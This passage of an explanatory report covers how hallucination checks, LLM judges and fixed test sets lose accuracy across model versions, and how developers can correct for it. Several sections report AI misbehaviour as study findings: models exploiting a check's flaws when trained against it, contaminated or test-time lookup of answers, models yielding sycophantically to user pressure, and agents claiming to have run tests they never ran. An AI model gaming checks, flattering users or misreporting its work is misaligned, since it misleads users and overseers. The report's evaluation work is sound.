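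A detector can also learn patterns specific to one model's replies. In *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) had six models write deliberately faulty chatbot replies, then trained each detector on one model's replies and tested it on the others'. The detector trained on Llama 2 13B had an F1 score of 0.977 on that model's replies but 0.651 on other models'. The one trained on Mixtral-Large fell only from 0.891 to 0.881. The higher initial score was therefore a worse guide to performance on other models, perhaps because Llama's faulty replies had a style that was easy to recognise.

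Three other studies found little or no loss. *HalluPeer* trained its detectors on errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted into reviews, and their F1 scores generally shifted by 0.05 or less on errors inserted by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a detector only on GPT-4o-mini's mathematical answers, and it still performed well on answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-7B. Rathmayr and colleagues left each of six models out of their detector's training data in turn. The score on the omitted model fell by 0.003 on average, with individual changes ranging from a loss of 0.018 to a gain of 0.013.

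These results are reassuring about switching between models of the same period, but less so about moving to a newer generation. In *HalluPeer*, every model inserted errors from the same list of types, which would make the errors similar across models. Rathmayr and colleagues used RAGTruth, whose answers all come from 2023 models. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) lists these as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

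Scoring a detector on several models' answers together can also make it look more accurate than it is on individual models. Rathmayr and colleagues' detector scored 0.924 on all six models' answers together but averaged 0.896 when each model was scored separately. The models' hallucination rates ranged from 9.3% to 55.8%, so a detector could get part of the higher score just by rating answers from the models that hallucinate most as more suspicious. To know whether a check works on a new version, a developer needs its score on that version alone.

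Few studies have directly tested grounding checks across successive versions of a model. None of the studies discussed here hand-labelled answers from an old and a new version of the same commercial model and ran the same check on both. The fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60% in the example is therefore an illustration, not a typical figure.

### What changes in the answers

#### Style and length

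A grounding check's score can depend on wording that doesn't affect whether the source supports a claim. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found that harmless edits changed some checks' scores more than correcting factual errors did. An update that only changes a model's writing style could therefore change the reported hallucination rate. Xie and colleagues instructed the models to match the tone and length of correct replies when writing faulty ones, so that their detectors would not rely on style.

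Length also matters because a longer answer gives the check more chances to raise a false alarm. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) sent dozens of models the same request for his biography, and the longest response was eight times as long as the shortest. If a check has an independent 1% chance of rejecting each sound claim and flags an answer whenever it rejects any claim, an update that lengthened answers from 10 claims to 30 would lower the share of fully sound answers that pass from about 90% to 74%.

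#### Errors of inference

The pharmacy leaflet in the earlier example allows one or two tablets at a time, at least four hours apart, and no more than eight in 24 hours. An older model might generate a false limit of ten tablets a day, which a check can catch by comparing two numbers. A newer model might generate "two tablets every four hours, day and night". The dose and the gap both match the leaflet, but together they add up to 12 tablets a day, which exceeds the limit of eight.

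Tang and colleagues suggest that summaries from the oldest models were easier to check because they contained obvious errors such as repetition. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models that are good at a task also tend to be good at judging it, so a judge that can't work out a total daily dose probably won't notice an overdose. Neither study measures how often newer models make errors of inference, so this explanation is plausible but not well tested.

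#### Many documents and tool results

A company may replace a chatbot that answers from one leaflet with an agent that also looks up orders, reads several documents and remembers earlier messages. A check that receives only the final answer and one document will miss errors that depend on the rest.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored live agents handling customers' transactions over several turns. The judge caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. For one batch, it reported a defect rate of 0%, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Some of these defects may not have been hallucinations, and the study doesn't show how well the judge would have done on a simpler product. But the results are a good reason to retest a check before using it on an agent.

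#### More claims from memory

A model with more factual knowledge may add true facts that its documents don't contain. A strict check flags them as unsupported, which raises the reported hallucination rate. A judge model may instead compare the answer with what it learned in training, a problem that *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* also warns about. The judge could then pass a true claim that the source doesn't support, or reject a claim that correctly follows a source newer than the judge's training data.

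*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested detectors on long answers from five models. Every detector did better on text from smaller models than from larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models may state correct facts that a smaller detector doesn't know and so mistakes for hallucinations. The study tested whether statements were true, not whether a document supported them, but it still suggests that a company that upgrades its model and keeps a small, cheap check should expect more false alarms.

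#### Training against a similar check

Rewarding a model for passing a check can favour answers that exploit the check's mistakes as well as answers with fewer hallucinations. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* shows that adding innocuous sentences with no real content to a summary raised most checks' scores, although a judge based on ChatGPT was the most resistant.

That experiment shows a weakness, but not that a model would find it during training. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, looked for a similar effect by revising research proposals over six rounds to satisfy a judge, and found no moderate or large gain specific to that judge. Training gives a model far more than six attempts, though, so it would be prudent to evaluate a new version with a check that was not used in its training.

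### When the judge changes too

If the check is a language-model judge, its provider can update or retire it, which can change the measured hallucination rate for the same answers. Monperrus listed the false claims he had found in the biographies and asked five judges to identify which ones appeared in each text.

| Judge | Share of false claims found | Share of flags that were correct | Flags per 100 real false claims |
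|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 25% | 134 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57% | 61% | 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 65% | 135 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 72% | 128 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 99% | 89 |

The last column divides the share found by the share correct. Switching the judge from GPT-5.2 to Gemini 3 Pro would lower the reported number of hallucinations by about a third, even if the biographies stayed the same. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 would report almost the same number, although GPT-4o-mini finds far fewer of the real ones. The exact figures may not apply to other tasks, because they come from one person's biography and the judges had a list of what to look for.

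A newer judge is not reliably stricter or better. Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 seemed stricter than Gemma 3 on a small set of chosen examples, but the difference shrank on the wider pool and could have been due to chance.

The update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 had a much worse result. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top-rated 30% changed. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and its lists of defects helped to separate good proposals from bad ones, so someone who read a few explanations would have concluded that the judge was working. The same version didn't have this problem on a set of code reviews, so a judge needs testing on the task it will do.

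*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive judges on four sets of human judgements. None of the nine comparisons between neighbouring MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7, showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. Among the Qwen3 models, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a reliable improvement, on two of the four sets. These comparisons test general judgements of quality, not groundedness, but a developer can't assume that grounding checks behave any better.

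#### Judges and their own family

A judge may favour answers from its own family of models. If so, a company that uses an OpenAI judge might see its reported hallucination rate fall when it switches its chatbot to an OpenAI model, even if the answers are no better.

*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers too highly, while weaker Claude models showed almost no such bias and Llama 3 8B rated its own answers too low. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so this bias is easy to overestimate. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgements of their quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* finds that much of the preference is deserved. Harmful self-preference persists mainly on questions the judge itself gets wrong,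 and longer reasoning before the verdict reduces it.

Self-preference seems to matter less when the question is narrow. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) had models judge short answers taken from a passage and found little sign of it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to decide whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. The judge's net error was −4.1 percentage points for the model from its own vendor and −3.9 for the other three, and the difference was not significant. Whether a document supports a claim is also a fairly narrow question, so I don't expect self-preference to be the largest source of error in most grounding checks.

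### Freezing the judge or re-scoring old answers

The simplest way to keep a trend comparable is to freeze the judge, which means keeping the same version, prompt and settings for as long as possible. Artificial Analysis still grades HealthBench, a medical test, with GPT-4.1, and on its AA-Briefcase test the same judge always grades a given rubric item. But a provider can withdraw a frozen judge, and an old judge may be too weak to catch a new model's errors.

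The alternative is to adopt the new judge and use it to re-score saved answers from the old model. The same judge then scores both models, and the developer can choose the more accurate one. The developer must also have saved the exact documents that went with those answers, but re-scoring costs little. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) puts the price of a call to a strong judge at $0.00156, so re-scoring 10,000 answers would cost about $16.

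Zhang and Yang found that converting the old scores with a single formula instead, such as adding 0.3 to each, could correct the average but accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual items' scores changed. They propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on examples of known quality. If it gives nearly everything the same score, the developer shouldn't use it. If it ranks the examples differently, the old answers need re-scoring, and if it only shifts every score, a conversion is enough. They chose the exact cutoffs after seeing some of their data, although the rule also gave the right diagnosis for two later pairs of judges.

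For most teams, re-scoring is better for comparing two versions, and freezing the judge is useful for daily monitoring between judge updates. Neither guarantees a fair comparison, because even an unchanged judge can catch one model's errors better than another's.

#### Finding out which one changed

When a monitored score drops, either the product or the judge could have changed. To tell which, Li sets aside a fixed set of human-labeled answers, called anchors, and has the current judge re-score some of them at regular intervals. The answers and labels never change, so if the judge's scores move away from the labels, the judge must have changed.

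Li tested this by switching the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through a stream of answers. The method correctly identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs, and in 110 of 120 runs when Li instead gave the judge a stricter prompt. The whole monitoring system costs about 64% as much as running the strong judge on every answer. A common alternative is to repeat an ordinary significance test every time a new score arrives, but this raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

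Anchors would not detect the problem in the worked example, though, because the judge is as accurate as ever on the old model's answers and misses more errors only in the new model's. The anchors would show that the judge had not changed, and the dashboard would show an improvement.

### Labelling a sample from every version

To measure the check's accuracy on a new version, people have to label some of that version's answers. The sample should be random and include answers the check did not flag. In the worked example, people who read only the 116 flagged answers would miss the 48 hallucinations among the other 884. The labellers also shouldn't see the check's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed its judge's verdicts on the labelling form and acknowledges that this could pull people's labels towards the judge's.

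Labelling takes more work than any other remedy. The two students who labelled claims for HalluHard did about 12 an hour, and at that rate 300 short answers with one claim each would take 25 hours. In the worked example, a random sample of 300 would contain about 36 hallucinations, and the check would flag about 22 of them. A sample of that size is enough to estimate the true hallucination rate as 12%, give or take 3.7 points. The estimate of the check's sensitivity is much less precise, at 60% give or take 16 points, because only the hallucinated answers count towards it.

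### Correcting the reported rate

Once developers know a check's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct its reported rate. The reported rate consists of real hallucinations the check caught and sound answers it wrongly flagged:

reported = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true = (reported + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

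Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a method for dividing up the labelling to narrow that interval.

For the new model in the worked example, the numerator is 0.116 + 0.95 − 1, or 0.066. With the new sensitivity of 60%, the denominator is 0.55 and the formula gives 12%, the correct rate. With the old sensitivity of 80%, the denominator is 0.75 and the result is 8.8%, which is much further from the correct rate than the uncorrected 11.6%. The developer would wrongly conclude that the rate had fallen from 10%.

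#### Borrowed error rates

Researchers often assume that error rates are fixed. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of peer-review comments made similar points. The researchers measured the model's sensitivity (87.1%) and specificity (96.8%) on 164 labelled pairs, then applied the formula to 65,704 pairs. Some of those pairs compared two human reviewers. The labelled set had no pairs of that type, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the same error rates apply to them.

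*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which a judge ranked two models in the wrong order. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting the scores with one shared set of error rates for both models widened the false gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, which made the wrong ranking look more certain.

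The formula divides by Youden's *J*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so error rates that suited one model were badly wrong for the other, and dividing by a small number magnified the mistake. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Successive versions of one model will usually differ less than Gemma and Qwen do, but a developer should still compare *J* for both versions before reusing old error rates.

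#### Too few labels

The correction can also fail because the labelled sample is too small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* used only three labelled examples to estimate specificity for one film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five*, the judge's rate was 0%, which the correction cannot make positive at any sensitivity or specificity.

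In the worked example, with 300 labels, the formula adds little to a direct count of the hallucinations in the labelled sample. The direct count gives a range of about 8% to 16%. If the true sensitivity is between 44% and 76%, the corrected rate is between about 9% and 17%, even when the specificity is known exactly. The formula is more useful when the same labels can correct many later batches, such as weekly reports on one version. The labels stop being valid when the model or judge changes, and they may stop being valid when customers start asking different kinds of questions.

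Fiedler got better results from PPI++, a method that starts from people's labels and uses the check only to adjust them:

estimate = rate in labelled sample + *λ* × (reported rate for all answers − reported rate in labelled sample)

The weight *λ* is larger when the check agrees more closely with people. In the worked example, the best value is about 0.57. If people find hallucinations in 12% of the sample, and the check flags 11% of the sample but 11.6% of all answers, the estimate is 12 + 0.57 × 0.6 points, or about 12.3%. If the check has scored a very large number of answers, this adjustment narrows the margin of error from 3.7 points to about 3.1, as much as labelling another 135 answers would.

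PPI++ is safer because it gives a poor check a low weight, but it needs fresh labels for each version. It also can't fully correct for a very poor judge. In the biology comparison, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

### New thresholds and extra judges

If sensitivity falls, a developer can make the check flag answers more readily. Suppose a new threshold raises sensitivity on the new model from 60% back to 80% but lowers specificity from 95% to 85%. Out of 1,000 answers, the check would catch 24 more hallucinations and wrongly flag 88 more sound answers. That might be worthwhile for a pharmacy that has people review flagged answers, but not for a shop that blocks them automatically.

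The developer needs one set of labelled answers to choose the threshold and another to measure the new error rates, because a threshold will look better than it is on the answers used to choose it. After the threshold changes, the old and new models' hallucination rates can't be compared unless the developer applies the new threshold to the old model's answers too. If the new model's hallucinations get about the same scores as its sound answers, no threshold will separate them, and the developer needs a better check.

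Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. But when Yang and colleagues asked the same judge to vote several times, they found correlations between its errors of 0.66 to 0.97, so the extra votes barely improved accuracy. Combining different models also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

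Tamber and colleagues found a similar result with FaithJudge. A majority vote of Qwen 2.5 72B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 80.7%, only slightly above the 79.5% for GPT-4o alone. o3-mini, a stronger judge, did better on its own than the three models combined. A developer who can afford three calls per answer may do better to spend the money on one stronger judge.

Panels are more useful against favouritism. Artificial Analysis uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on AA-Briefcase to reduce bias towards any one family, although a single judge from the panel decides each item. A mixed panel also makes it easier to notice when one judge changes, because that judge's verdicts will begin to differ from the others'. But if a new model makes errors that all the judges miss, they will keep agreeing, and only human labels will show that the check has become less accurate.

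## Why do fixed test sets stop tracking new models?

A fixed test set stops tracking new models when they answer nearly all of its questions correctly or have seen the questions in training. It also stops tracking them when its reference answers or subjects are out of date. Replacing the questions fixes this but breaks the trend, because scores on the new questions aren't comparable with scores on the old ones. A developer can keep the trend by running the same models on both sets during the changeover.

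### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer separates them. For this reason, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond in September 2026 from its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. GPQA Diamond has 198 science questions, on which experts with PhDs score 65%. Suppose a model gets 188 of them right and its successor gets 193, correcting five of the ten errors and making no new ones. The error rate has halved, but five changes would all go in the same direction by chance about 6% of the time, so the test can't confirm the improvement.

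Tests of groundedness can saturate too. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports one of the best results on Vectara's leaderboard of summaries in October 2025, equivalent to seven hallucinated summaries per thousand. A rival with ten would have a rate about 43% higher, but chance could easily explain the difference. Vectara's own classifier labels the summaries, and if it wrongly flagged one sound summary in 200, about five of the seven would be false alarms.

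One remedy is to leave easy questions out of the score. CritPt v2 has 70 physics research problems, and at launch seven frontier models solved 30 of them in all five attempts. Artificial Analysis still runs all 70 but counts only the other 40 towards its index. If two models both solve the 30 easy problems, and one solves 10 of the hard ones while the other solves 20, they score 57% and 71% on the full test but 25% and 50% on the hard subset. The gap looks wider on the subset, but the models still differ by ten problems, so dropping the easy ones saves money without making the comparison more certain. Only adding new questions that the models answer differently can make it more certain.

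Easy questions are still useful for testing updates, because a new version may fail one that every earlier model got right. Running the full CritPt test instead of only the hard subset would reveal such a failure.

### The revision of AA-Omniscience

Jackson and colleagues built AA-Omniscience from questions that were hard for the leading models of 2025. At its launch that November, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models had net scores (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) only slightly above zero. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro soon scored 13, compared with 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus, and only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero. The top score on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard later reached 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In their results from shortly before the revision, GPT-6 Astra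 scored 44 on its high setting and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43 on its maximum setting.

A score of 44 out of a possible 100 doesn't suggest a saturated test, but many of the individual questions were saturated. For version 1.1, in October 2026, Artificial Analysis made four changes:

- It removed the saturated questions.
- It removed the 600 questions it had published with the original version.
- It added new questions.
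- It rewrote questions that were ambiguous or contained errors.

The set shrank from 6,000 questions to 3,000. Of the questions removed, 600 had been published, so at least 2,400 others must have been saturated, plus one more for each new question added.

Artificial Analysis published the old and new net scores side by side. Most models scored lower on version 1.1, which the company attributes to the dataset rather than a regression in the models. The arithmetic supports this explanation. If a model answers 55 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, and abstains on 15, its net score is 25. If 30 of the questions are saturated and the model gets them all right, removing them leaves 25 right answers, 30 wrong answers and 15 abstentions. The net score falls to −7 and accuracy falls from 55% to 36%, even though no answer has changed.

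The hallucination rate in this example stays at 30 out of 45, because Artificial Analysis divides wrong answers by non-correct responses and neither number changes. Removing saturated questions therefore affects the published hallucination rate much less than it affects accuracy or the net score. The new and rewritten questions could still change the rate, so a hallucination rate from the original version isn't a safe baseline either.

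Claude Fable 5.1's score instead rose from 43 to 46. Removing questions that a model answers correctly can only lower its net score, so the rise must have another cause. The new questions may have suited Fable, the corrections may have given it credit for answers that were marked wrong under the old reference answers, or the model may have run in a slightly different configuration. Artificial Analysis made all its changes together, so these explanations are hard to separate.

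The judge probably isn't responsible. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already switched the AA-Omniscience judge from Gemini 3 Flash Preview to GPT-5.6 Luna on 6 August and updated its published results, and version 1.1 uses the same judge. The switch was part of an update to four tests, which moved most models by less than a point on the overall index but raised Muse Spark 1.2 by 2.7 points. Scores published in November 2025 and November 2026 therefore come from different judges as well as different questions.

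The top scores from before and after the revision also can't be read as a single series. The best net score was 44 shortly before the revision and 54 on 1 November 2026, but that difference combines the progress of new models with the effect of new questions. Gemini 4 Carbon's eight-point lead over Fable 5.1 is a valid comparison because both scores come from version 1.1. An earlier revision of the whole Intelligence Index changed the top score much more. When Artificial Analysis replaced three older tests in version 4.0, the top score fell from 73 to 50, The Decoder reported, although no model had become worse.

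### Contamination

A test is contaminated for a model if the model's training data included the test's questions or answers. The model can then recite answers it couldn't otherwise have given, which lowers its hallucination rate on the test but not for users. Outsiders can rarely prove contamination, because developers seldom publish their training data. Artificial Analysis has given more weight to unpublished test sets "to prevent gaming", but this precaution doesn't show that any developer gamed the old ones.

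Comparing scores on public and private questions is a more direct test. If models had learned the public questions, they should do better on those than on private questions of the same difficulty. When AA-Omniscience v1.1 launched, Artificial Analysis made this comparison for 86 models. The correlation between public and private net scores was 0.991, and on average the models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

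The correlation shows that models rank almost identically on both sets, but it would be just as high if every model scored five points better on the public one. The average difference rules out such a general gain. It is less informative about any single model, because one that scored ten points better on the public questions would raise the average difference by only about 0.12 points.

This comparison also came too early to show much about contamination, because Artificial Analysis had just replaced every public question and the models had had little opportunity to train on the new ones. The result is good evidence that the public questions are as hard as the private ones. If newer models start to score several points higher on the public questions than on the private ones, the most likely explanation would be contamination, since scores on the two sets started out level.

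Models that can use tools may also look up answers during the test. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test in the same index, scans for attempts in which the model looked up the solution and scores them zero. A factual test with web access needs a similar safeguard if its answers are online.

### Errors in the answer key

Some of a model's apparent hallucinations are mistakes in the test. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, had some wrong or unreliable reference answers, leaned towards certain topics, and included redundant questions. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research made SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 questions, to address these faults.

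Each fault distorts a comparison differently. A wrong reference answer causes the test to mark a true statement as false. A bias towards certain topics gives a model's knowledge of them extra weight. Redundant questions count one gap in a model's knowledge several times, much as a misread document is counted several times in a grounding test.

Wrong reference answers distort a test's results more as models improve. Suppose 3% of a test's reference answers are wrong, and a model answers every question but never gives the same wrong answer as the reference. The table shows the error rate that would be measured.

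| True error rate | Reported error rate | Share of reported errors that are the test's fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.7% | 21% |
| 5% | 7.9% | 36% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 75% |

An update that halved the true hallucination rate from 10% to 5% would appear to reduce it by only 38%. At a true rate of 1%, most of the reported hallucinations would be correct answers. An answer key that was good enough for o4-mini, which got about three-quarters of SimpleQA wrong, may therefore be too unreliable for a model that gets almost everything right.

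Cleaning a test can change what it measures. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, now has a 1,000-question version called HLE-Diamond, which its makers refined with help from researchers. Artificial Analysis tested models on 2,158 text-only questions from the original before switching to HLE-Diamond, where 272 questions include an image. A model that can't read images gets only the text of those questions, and its answers still count. That alone could lower its score after the switch, however good the corrections were.

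### Answers that go out of date

A correct reference answer can become wrong as facts change. Hu and colleagues, whose test asks models to choose between two similar scientists, warn that scientists receive new honours, change jobs and move into new fields. For example, if a question rules out one candidate because she has never won a certain prize, it stops working once she wins it. As a precaution, they recommend treating the answers as tied to the dataset's date and checking them again before using them much later. They don't report how many answers have already changed.

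Out-of-date answers in the key are particularly misleading in a comparison between versions, because they count against the model with newer knowledge. The new model appears to hallucinate when it gives the current fact, while the old model gets credit for repeating the outdated one. In the earlier example of an evaluation suite with 1,000 questions, 50 answers became wrong after an update and 30 became right, which counted as a regression. If 20 of the 50 were marked wrong only because the key was out of date, correcting those 20 entries, or 2% of the key, would move them from newly wrong to newly right. The split would then be 30 newly wrong and 50 newly right, an improvement as large as the original regression.

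SimpleQA tries to keep its answer key from going out of date by including only questions whose answers shouldn't change. That works for a general-knowledge quiz, but a test of a shop's chatbot has to cover current prices and the returns policy, because customers ask about them.

### Questions people no longer ask

Even a test with hard, secret and correct questions loses its value if people start using models for something else. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) shifted its index towards agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. It replaced a simulated telecoms helpdesk with a banking one and adopted a newer set of command-line tasks for agents. In September it added a test of office work and another based on 4,592 pages of PDFs. These changes reflect a benchmark company's judgement about what people use models for, so they are weaker evidence of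 a shift than a measurement of real use would be.

AA-Omniscience stayed in the index throughout, but its short closed-book questions can't show whether an agent will misreport a contract or claim to have run a test it never ran. A model could improve on these questions and still make more false statements to its users, who now mostly give it long tasks.

A change in what users ask about can raise the hallucination rate they experience even if the model stays the same. Suppose a pharmacy chatbot hallucinates in 2% of answers about orders and opening hours and in 12% of answers about drug interactions. If interactions make up 10% of questions, the overall rate is 3%. If their share grows to 30%, the overall rate rises to 5%, but the rate measured on a test set with the original mix will stay at 3%. The developer can correct this without writing new questions by reporting each topic separately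 and weighting the results by the current mix. The developer needs new questions when customers ask about something the old set doesn't cover.

### The case for leaving the questions alone

All these faults are reasons to revise a test, but only identical questions allow a direct comparison between versions. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) shows how much fixed prompts can reveal. Parikh, of Cornell Tech, wrote several small tests, published the prompts, and sent them unchanged to models that many developers released over four years.

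The tests use three kinds of scoring:

- Where the prompt allows only a fixed reply, such as yes or no, a program checks for an exact match.
- For open conversations, Parikh read a sample, wrote a list of behaviours to look for, and had language models from several developers mark them in every transcript. For the behaviours behind the main findings, their agreement with a person who hadn't seen the marks was 0.80 to 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, apart from one at 0.54.
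- For coding agents, software records what the agent did to the files, and Parikh compares that record with what the agent told the user.

At September 2026 prices, the tests without agents cost a median of three cents per model, and the coding test cost about two dollars for each combination of model and software, so one person can afford to repeat them for every release.

In one test, models choose between two reasonable options, such as renting and buying, and the question sometimes ends with "right?" to invite agreement. Older GPT models endorsed an option four percentage points more often when the question ended that way, while newer ones endorsed it 28 points less often. Claude models went from seven points more to 32 points less, and Qwen models from 16 more to 11 less. Two models released during the study fitted the trend.

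When "maybe?" replaced "right?", all 45 models agreed more often than they did with the neutral question, and the average gap between the two endings was 25 points. That is almost as large as the whole 27-point change across generations of Qwen. If Parikh had improved the wording halfway through, nobody could have separated the effect of the new word from the effect of the new models.

In another test, a user pressures a model, for example by insisting that 5 × 9 = 54 or begging for a backdated doctor's note. Among 38 models, the oldest third gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. Current products differed sharply in the coding test, where a user insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. Claude Code never went along without mentioning the contradiction, while OpenAI's Codex went along without mentioning it in all six trials.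 Gemini 3.5 Flash did the same as Codex in three of six trials in Google's own software and in all six in OpenCode, so the software around a model needs to stay fixed as well as the questions.

These results aren't hallucination rates, although a model that agrees that 5 × 9 = 54 is stating a falsehood. The trends also have weaknesses that repeating the tests wouldn't fix. Parikh measured each behaviour with a single wording, switched reasoning off where possible in the tests without agents, and tested old models as providers serve them now, though they may have behaved differently at release. Newer models also differ from older ones in size and training, so the study can't show what caused the changes. Parikh acknowledges that published prompts can enter training data and recommends adding new ones alongside them.

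### Changing the questions without losing the trend

An overlap run tests the same models on the old and new sets at about the same time. Suppose a developer's old model hallucinates on 10% of the questions in set A. The developer then updates the model and switches to set B, which is harder, and the new model hallucinates on 15%. The model and the questions have both changed, so these two rates don't show whether the new model hallucinates more. Running both models on both sets adds the two missing rates, the old model's on set B and the new model's on set A.

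| | Set A | Set B | Effect of the new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 18% | +8 points |
| New model | 8% | 15% | +7 points |
| Effect of the new model | −2 points | −3 points | |

The new model hallucinates less on both sets, and the apparent rise came entirely from the harder questions. The developer still needs a paired test to check whether differences of two or three points are more than chance.

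An overlap run can't reliably convert scores on one set into scores on the other. Suppose a later model hallucinates on 12% of set B and isn't tested on set A. Subtracting the seven or eight points that the new questions added gives an estimate of 4% or 5% on set A, but scaling the rate down in proportion gives between 6% and 7%. Two models aren't enough to decide which method is better. It is safer to report the fall from 15% to 12% on set B, and to draw a break in any chart where the questions changed.

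Sometimes the two sets will rank the models differently. If the new model had scored 8% on set A but 20% on set B, it would look better than the old model on A and worse on B. Its training data might have included set A, it might be weaker on the subjects that set B adds, or set B might contain more faulty reference answers. Reading the answers that changed, or comparing the models on questions that both sets share, will often show which explanation is right.

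For this reason, replacing part of a set is better than replacing all of it. A suite of 1,000 questions could keep 400 as a stable core and rotate the other 600, replacing 300 of them every six months. Neighbouring editions would then share 700 questions, and an overlap run would require 1,300 answers from each model instead of 2,000. The core alone supports comparisons over several years, but less precisely. If an update changes the result on 8% of questions, a 400-question core can reliably detect only rises of about four points or more. The core will also age and eventually need replacing, with its own overlap run.

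The rotating questions should come from recent use, so that the suite stays close to what customers ask. Most of them should stay unpublished. Releasing a small sample, as Artificial Analysis does, lets outsiders judge their quality and helps the developer watch for contamination. Withholding questions doesn't fully protect them, though, because they reach the provider's servers whenever a hosted model answers them.

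Every reference answer needs a source and the date on which someone last checked it. When a new model disagrees with the answer key, the developer should check the key before counting a hallucination. The developer also has to check the key for questions that only the old model got wrong. If only the new model's apparent errors are re-examined, every correction will favour the new model and could hide a real regression. All of this has to happen before the provider retires the old model.
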